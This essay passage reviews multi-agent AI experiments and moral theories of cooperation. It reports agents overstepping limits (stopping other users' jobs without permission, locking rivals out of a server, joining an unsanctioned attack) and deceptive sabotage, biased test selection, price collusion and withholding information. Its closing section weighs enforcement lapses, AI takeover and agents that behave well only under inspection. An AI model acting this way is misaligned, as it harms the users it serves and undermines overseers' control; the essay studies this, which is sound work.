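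The obvious best policy is for each agent to ask for what it needs, answer every request and submit finished tasks. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, and the less capable o3-mini completed 50% as many.

To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. Agents mainly had to decide whether to help when requests were automatic, and only had to ask and submit their work when replies were automatic.

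| Model | Unaided | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |

On these figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to help but bad at asking for help. By contrast, o3 could do its own part almost perfectly once others were certain to reply, but it didn't send them what they needed. Yadav and colleagues also read thousands of the agents' private notes and found that several weak performers had explicitly decided to withhold information.

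The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. Unaided, it answered 95% of the requests it received, but its group did much worse when requests became automatic. An agent that didn't want to help is unlikely to have answered so many requests, so perhaps the number of automatic requests overwhelmed it. Some of what this test counts as unwillingness may therefore be confusion.

The remedies matched the causes of failure fairly well. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that had been holding back, and spelling out the procedure roughly doubled the performance of those that lacked the skill. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier and have successors, so their individual scores are mostly of historical interest.

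We can learn little about selfishness from this experiment, because withholding information neither raised nor lowered an agent's own revenue. But the instructions gave the agents a shared goal. If we take that as o3's goal, o3 fell much further short of it because it failed to cooperate. The agent claim is then true in this case, simply because an agent that wants the group to succeed has to help it.

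Yadav and colleagues found no clear relationship between general ability and group performance, but they tested only eight models, too few to rule one out. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open models in six games and found that larger ones came somewhat closer to the best outcome for the group. The largest had 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

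The type of game mattered much more than size. In a "weakest link" game, each player receives twice the lowest effort anyone makes, minus its own effort. Like a stag hunt, this rewards high effort as long as everyone else makes it too, and play came close to the best group outcome 64% of the time. In a commons game, where a player always gained by taking more, play came close to the best group outcome 0.5% of the time. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game also wrote more accurate reports when they worked in teams on data analysis with a shared budget. This held after the researchers controlled for general ability, so willingness to cooperate seems to be separate from that ability, and simple games can partly measure it.

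Newer agents can coordinate when they benefit from it. In Anthropic's version of the pricing experiments, three to eight sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and sellers without one still matched prices to the penny.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a situation much like the cluster. Four to 16 researchers each have an agent, and the agents share one overnight computing budget that can't cover all their jobs. In one scenario, four users want 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) from a budget of 100 million. Each user's message describes the deadlines for their jobs and what happens if they are missed, which makes clear how much the jobs matter.

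The researchers compared three arrangements. In one, a single coordinator served all the users. In the other two, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could send messages in only one of these. The scores are the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value.

| Model | One coordinator | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents that can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 64% | 30% | 7% |
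| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 32% | 12% | 2% |

These models are much newer than those in most of the other experiments, but they still did less than half as well with an agent for each user. A system that delivers 7% or 2% of what it could has almost stopped working, which seems to support the system claim.

But inactivity and unfinished work were bigger problems than greed. As groups grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Groups also spent much of their budget on jobs they never finished. No agent had taken responsibility for deciding which jobs should come first. When the researchers added an agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's work by value, the Claude groups of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

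Some agents also took charge by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value than other runs of the same scenario. The affected users probably wouldn't call this cooperation, but a group in which nobody interferes can waste its budget on unimportant work.

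The researchers found other causes of failure in other settings. At a simulated clinic, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded with 70.5% of urgent patients, compared with 84.3% for a coordinator. Often an agent knew that a patient was urgent but didn't book a same-day appointment. Three instructions about when and how to book raised the separate agents' success rate to 95.3%. When personal assistants ordered a meal or booked a trip together, the agent responsible for the order often placed it before reading the others' messages. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's earlier failures, while simply trying again fixed 45.5%.

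The 74 scenarios in MAMUBench, the benchmark built from three of these settings, therefore mostly measure the effects of organisation and don't compare selfish agents with cooperative ones. The coordinator is more like the merged agent that Wei Dai imagined, with one set of priorities and no other agent to bargain with. Its advantage is a reason to merge agents or appoint a leader where people can do so, but agents that belong to different companies and meet on the open internet may not have that option.

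The coding agents in *CooperBench* had similar trouble even though they shared a goal. They sent vague or badly timed messages, broke commitments and misjudged what their partners were doing. On average, their success rate was 30% lower when they worked together than when they worked alone.

Sometimes a group does have an advantage. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Running the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much computation. The separate agents had also been told to look in the core code, and roughly half of the group's finds were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of computation. They had only 12 flaws in common, so it would make sense to use both.

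Searching for flaws is easy to divide up, unlike building a computer game, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. When Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build games, all the games were bad. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 produced hundreds of conflicting changes that never went into the finished program. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, agents avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

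Groups may also fail to use what their members know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts they all had pointed to the wrong one. Each also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent that had all the facts was almost always right.

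### Agents with incompatible tasks

Better organisation can't satisfy every agent when only one can complete its task. Anthropic had three copies of a model work on the same server for four hours. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others were there.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, using increasingly aggressive and sometimes deceptive methods. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model and sorted the outcomes into four types: one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, all of them agreed to stop, or the conflict never ended.

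Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to sort out the contradictory instructions.

The 98% figure gives some support to the optimists who expect capable agents to avoid damaging conflict, but less than it first appears to. The agents made peace only after they had begun to fight, whereas the optimists expect them to settle beforehand. In some runs, Mythos agents locked the others out and only later reversed this and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that agents don't simply get better at making peace as their other abilities improve, and that more capable agents can also resort to force more quickly.

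The fighting may have started partly because each agent saw its work disappear before it had any idea what the others wanted. Some agents stopped once they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. The conflict remained, however, because the server could run only one version of the program.

Peace did not clearly serve each agent's goal. An agent that locked out its rivals could finish its assigned rewrite, at least until somebody intervened, while one that stopped and called for a human left its task undone. The truce was therefore a sacrifice for an agent that cared only about its task. If the agent also cared about what the people who assigned the three tasks would want, stopping was probably the sensible choice, since none of them is likely to have wanted a damaged server.

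In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to test the three versions and keep the one that performed best. This is close to the idea of replacing a fight with a harmless contest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two kept to the agreement and handed over the program, giving up their assigned tasks.

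## Is cooperation for advantage what morality asks for?

People tend to admire someone who keeps a promise even when doing so leaves them worse off, as the agents that lost the performance test did, and to think less of someone who keeps it only because breaking it would be worse for them. The two may behave identically for years, but only the first meets the moral requirement to cooperate whether or not it is to their advantage.

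Some philosophers think the contrast between morality and cooperation for advantage is exaggerated, because they see moral rules as terms that rational agents would accept for their own benefit. If they are right, a proof that advanced agents gain by cooperating would also establish much of what those agents ought to do.

### Morality as a bargain

This view is called contractarianism, and it descends from Hobbes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* quotes Jan Narveson's two reasons for accepting morality: other people can hurt us, and we can all gain by cooperating with them. The view doesn't require that anyone actually agreed to anything. Hume objected that our ancestors' consent can't bind us, and Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. Most contractarians therefore use the hypothetical agreement only to work out what rationality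 requires of agents who can gain from one another.

Gauthier's bargainers take no interest in one another's welfare. This sounds cold, but it has a point. If affection counted in the bargain, people who care about others would get worse terms because they would settle for less. Gauthier thought his theory could help feminists for this reason, since it condemns arrangements that people would find too costly if they did not care about those who benefit. (Claude's "overly nice" play in the contract experiments is a mild case of the same problem.)

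In 2013 Gauthier proposed that the bargainers choose the outcome in which the smallest *proportionate gain* is as large as possible. A party's proportionate gain is

(what it gets − its minimum)/(its maximum − its minimum),

where the minimum gives it none of the benefits of cooperation and the maximum gives it all of them.

The result of bargaining depends heavily on where the parties start. If the agents disputing 100 machines bargain from what each expects from a fight, the drug agent can get between 50 and 70, and a 60–40 split gives each agent half of its possible gain. The drug agent gets more only because it is better at fighting. Rawls said that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. Gauthier agreed that threats should not count, and required that nobody start from a position gained by making others worse off. Without the threat of a fight, neither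 agent starts with any of the new machines, and the same formula gives them 50 each.

But why should the drug agent give up its advantage before the bargaining begins? Gauthier answers that people don't willingly keep agreements that rest on coercion. That is a good reason if the threat is about to disappear, but not if the drug agent will be just as strong tomorrow. Critics suspect that contractarians get fair results by assuming fairness at the start.

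### When cheating is safe

Suppose the agents have settled their rules, and one night the cluster's logging fails. The drug agent can overdraw with no chance of discovery. The bargain explains why the agent wanted everyone to have the rule, but not why it should keep the rule that night.

Jean Hampton made a similar objection to Hobbes. If greed and fear prevent people from cooperating before the contract, people will still be greedy and afraid after it. If the logic of the Prisoner's Dilemma prevents them, the same logic gives them reason to break the contract. Gauthier replied that a rational agent would turn itself into one that keeps its agreements, but this benefits the agent only if others can detect the change reliably enough. Hampton doubted that purely self-interested agents could make this change without some natural inclination to morality.

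Even if Gauthier's reply succeeds, it may give the wrong kind of reason. Nicholas Southwood points out that a contractarian who cheats a partner has made a mistake about its own interests, so it should feel annoyed with itself, as it might after a bad investment, rather than guilty. Yet guilt seems to be the right response to wronging someone. Contractarians can answer that the partner's interests helped to shape the rules. Gauthier also describes a "liberal individual" who lives by such rules and comes to value doing so. This is believable about people, but it means that agents adopt the rules for advantage and keep following them for some other reason.

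### Those with nothing to offer

If morality consists of terms people agree to for mutual gain, it is unclear what anyone owes to those who can offer nothing. Hume raised this problem with his example of powerless creatures. According to Peter Vallentyne, Gauthier accepted the harsh answer that animals, children, severely disabled people and future generations are not parties to the agreement.

Van Schoelandt distinguishes several versions of this objection in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (2022). One is that a system based on mutual advantage could never protect the vulnerable. This is plainly false of people who are only temporarily weak. Everyone is helpless when asleep but can return a favour or an injury after waking. Vanderschraaf argues in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) that even people who can never contribute could receive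 the benefits of justice, because the theory does not reserve those benefits for contributors.

Suppose, in the cluster example, that a small charity keeps its records on one machine, which would be worth a quarter of a job a day to either agent. The charity can neither help the agents nor retaliate. The agents adopt a rule that taking its machine counts as overdrawing, and each will respond to a breach by overdrawing forever. At δ = 0.8, an agent that keeps the rule can expect 10 jobs in total. One that overdraws and takes the machine gets at most 3¼ jobs on the first day and 1¼ a day afterwards, for a total of 8¼. Each agent gets more jobs by keeping the rule, so the charity is safe even if neither agent cares about it.

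A rule that lets the two agents divide the charity's machine is also stable, and it gives each of them an extra eighth of a job every day, so self-interested bargainers would choose it. Van Schoelandt grants that the theory can't guarantee protection, and argues that contractarians must say a guarantee is too much to demand. How likely protection is depends on the society.

Other contractarians try to include the vulnerable in the bargain. Lawrence Becker suggests insurance that would pay for the care of anyone who needs it. Suppose that care costs 100, that 5% of people already need it, and that everyone else has a 1% chance of needing it. If everyone paid the same premium, it would have to be about 6, but the cover is worth only 1 on average to someone who knows they are healthy. Rawls avoided this difficulty by imagining bargainers who, unlike Gauthier's, don't know who they are.

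Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that people who depend on care contribute by building trust, which reduces the effort needed to enforce everyone's agreements. Andrew Cohen suggests that one contractor could insist that the others respect a third party, as a dog owner might refuse to deal with anyone who won't recognise duties to the dog. Both proposals could protect some of those Gauthier left out. But the dog's standing would last only as long as its owner cared about it and had something to bargain with.

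### Bargains against other people

Leaving people out is worse when the agreement is about how to use them. In *The Sexual Contract*, Carole Pateman describes an implicit agreement among men to dominate women, and Charles Mills makes a parallel argument about white supremacy in *The Racial Contract*. The parties to such an agreement can all gain from it while treating one another fairly and keeping their promises. If the agreement were rational for them, contractarianism would seem to justify it.

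Contractarians reply that excluding women and non-white people isn't rational, because they can contribute as much as anyone and excluding them wastes gains that everyone could share. The waste was enormous, but this reply makes the case against slavery depend on what the slaves could have produced as free partners. On this view, a slaveholder who correctly calculated that slavery was profitable would apparently have had no reason to stop.

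### What nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also uses agreement, but it starts from the equal moral status of the people concerned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that, in Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. To judge a principle, we compare individual objections to it with individual objections to the alternatives. If a principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden someone else more, I can't reasonably reject it.

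This addresses the cases that caused trouble for the contractarian. On the night when the logs fail, the fund loses two jobs and the drug company gains one under a principle that allows secret overdrawing. The fund can therefore reasonably reject that principle, even if it never finds out about the overdrawing. The people who run the charity can object to losing their only machine, and the strength of their objection does not depend on whether they can retaliate.

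A contractarian wants to justify its conduct to others because this helps it get what it wants from them. A contractualist wants this justification for its own sake, but Scanlon doesn't claim to prove from outside morality that everyone must have this desire. An AI that only wants to count grains of sand, to use Bostrom's example, could understand the whole theory and still have no reason, given that goal, to act on it. A contractualist may well be right that the AI would be acting wrongly, but that won't change what the AI does.

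Contractualism also has gaps. It grounds moral status in the capacity to assess reasons, so it is unclear how it applies to animals. Scanlon accepts that it covers only the part of morality that concerns what we owe to one another.

### Morality as evolved cooperation

A different way to connect the two is to say that morality exists because cooperation paid our ancestors. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that morality is a collection of evolved and invented solutions to problems of cooperation. They take seven kinds of behaviour from game theory: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting prior possession. They then searched ethnographic writing on 60 societies for moral judgments of these kinds. They found 962, of which 961 were favourable. (The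 exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance.)

The near-unanimity is striking, but the method contributed to it, because a mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted as approval. The researchers also looked only for cooperative behaviour, so they couldn't learn how much of morality is about something else. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the study, notes that people everywhere also moralise about sex and the treatment of corpses, and that animals cooperate without any apparent notion of right and wrong. Curry and colleagues think many rules like those on sex and corpses will turn out to be about cooperation too. For example, leaving a corpse unburied can expose others to disease.

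Their list offers outsiders little protection. Helping one's group includes favoring its members, and respecting property includes not stealing "from your group at least".

Tomasello focuses more on how people came to care about cooperating. In *Précis of a natural history of human morality* (2018), he suggests that by about 400,000 years ago, some early humans could get most of their food only by working together. Anyone who hogged the catch or couldn't coordinate would find no partners and go hungry. Because hunting partners needed each other and could swap roles, they came to see each other as equally deserving. They also made joint commitments, and someone who broke one would accept the partner's blame as fair. Later, as groups grew and competed, these attitudes spread to everyone who shared a culture. In line with this, Tomasello (2019) reports that children's sense of obligation first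 appears within activities they share with a partner.

In this account, people who cared about their partners did better than people who didn't, but their care wasn't calculated. BSPS's review, *A Natural History of Human Morality*, stresses that Tomasello wants to explain how humans came to respond to non-instrumental reasons, not to debunk morality. His account is therefore compatible with the moral claim. It also explains why people may withhold fairness from those outside their group.

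Neither theory shows whether they are right to withhold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes how people actually make moral judgments and behave from how we ought to live. Natural selection may explain why people favour their own group, but that explanation doesn't justify doing so. Our capacity for arithmetic presumably evolved too, but we don't check a sum by studying how that capacity evolved. People may also have used their evolved intelligence to discover moral truths that their ancestors had no use for, such as that the suffering of distant strangers matters. Philosophers disagree about whether such truths exist, and the history of cooperation can't settle the question.

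### Judging collusion

Collusion separates these theories because the colluders may cooperate perfectly. In the market with two sellers, forming a cartel gained the sellers 4 and cost their customers 14. A contractarian can condemn this, since the customers could pay the sellers 5 to go on competing and both sides would do better than under the cartel. (Paying people not to conspire does reward the threat, though.)

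No such bargain exists when two AIs take people's last ten machines. The AIs gain exactly what the people lose, so no alternative is better for everyone. If the people can't resist and have nothing to sell, a contractarian can object only by appealing to a rule that nobody may profit by making others worse off, and the AIs will ask why they should accept that rule.

Curry and colleagues discuss thieves who loyally work together to rob a bank, and predict that people will condemn cooperation only when it defeats some larger cooperation. This fits most bank robberies, but it is less clear what larger cooperation the AIs would be defeating if their victims had nothing to contribute.

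The people who lose their machines can reasonably reject any principle that permits the seizure, so contractualism gives the right answer. The cartel is a harder case for it. If the loss of 14 is spread over a million customers, each loses almost nothing, while each seller gains 2. Comparing objections one at a time therefore seems to favour the sellers. Contractualists can reply that an objection needn't be about the size of a loss. Suppose a lawn will survive as long as nine people in ten keep off it. Those who keep off can reasonably object if the exemptions go to a privileged group, even though one more walker would do no harm. In the same way, customers can object that the sellers have exempted themselves from a rule everyone else has to follow.

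Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned attack on another company. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical, but joined partly from a general inclination to help their peers. Helping one's peers does not excuse wronging somebody outside the group. The case also suggests, worryingly, that teaching agents to recognise wrongdoing won't always be enough to prevent it.

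### Trading partners or shared values

Matthew Barnett points out that an AI can meet Paul Christiano's definition of alignment, which is trying to do what a person wants, either because it shares the person's values or because it is paid. An AI that wanted only paperclips could do a job well and spend its wages on paperclips, and both sides would gain.

Barnett thinks sharing values is much harder to achieve than trade, because a small difference between an AI's values and ours could have very large effects if the AI pursued its own hard enough. Trade requires only a setting in which agreements benefit both sides. He expects law and custom to provide that setting even between unequal parties, partly because AIs that will one day be obsolete have their own reason to protect those who already are.

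The practical case for relying on incentives is strong. A penalty for overdrawing deters the drug agent, the fund agent and the sand counter, as long as each has something to lose. The operator can check whether the penalty is working by reading the logs, but has no reliable way to read an agent's motives. If the penalty is too low, the operator can raise it, whereas correcting the values of a powerful agent that resists correction could be much harder.

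The case for values starts from the possibility that enforcement will fail, as it does on the night when the logs fail. Suppose enforcement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of lapsing on any given day. The chance of at least one lapse over 1,000 days is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This would hardly matter on the cluster, where a lapse means that someone loses a job or two. But if a single lapse would let an AI take control permanently, people who relied on incentives alone would probably lose control within three years.

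Now suppose that the developers are 90% sure the AI would behave well even if nobody could stop it. The risk from relying on its values alone is 10%, and with enforcement as well it falls to about 6%. So it makes sense to use both. (This treats the two kinds of failure as independent, which is optimistic. An agent that wants to defect will look for lapses and may be able to cause them.)

However, the 90% figure would be hard to justify, especially under enforcement. An agent that respects others and one that only fears the penalty would both comply while inspections continue, so a hundred days without a violation are little evidence of what either would do without inspections. Developers could suspend inspections to find out, but a capable agent might recognise the test.

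Some people think AI systems already have suitable values. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models have no drive to survive or dominate, because they didn't evolve as organisms that must keep themselves alive. He argues that they absorb human values from their training text, so the main task is to make sure they apply those values intelligently. Models probably do learn a great deal about human morality this way. But human writing is also full of loyalty to one's own side, and the July attack suggests that agents can do harm together without an evolved urge to dominate.

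Tomasello's account of early human hunters offers some hope that incentives can produce values. In this account, hunters rewarded partners who behaved well, and over time this led people to care about one another even when they expected no reward. Training might do something similar for AI agents. It might equally produce agents that behave well only when they expect someone to check. Even the hunters seem to have cared only about members of their own group.

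An agent that simply valued cooperation could therefore join its peers against everyone else. To be reliable when the incentives are gone, it would also have to care whether the people its actions affect could reasonably object, including people who can neither help nor harm it. This is a demanding standard, but it doesn't require the agent to share all of anyone's goals. The drug agent and the fund agent could both leave the charity's machine alone while still disagreeing about what the cluster is for.
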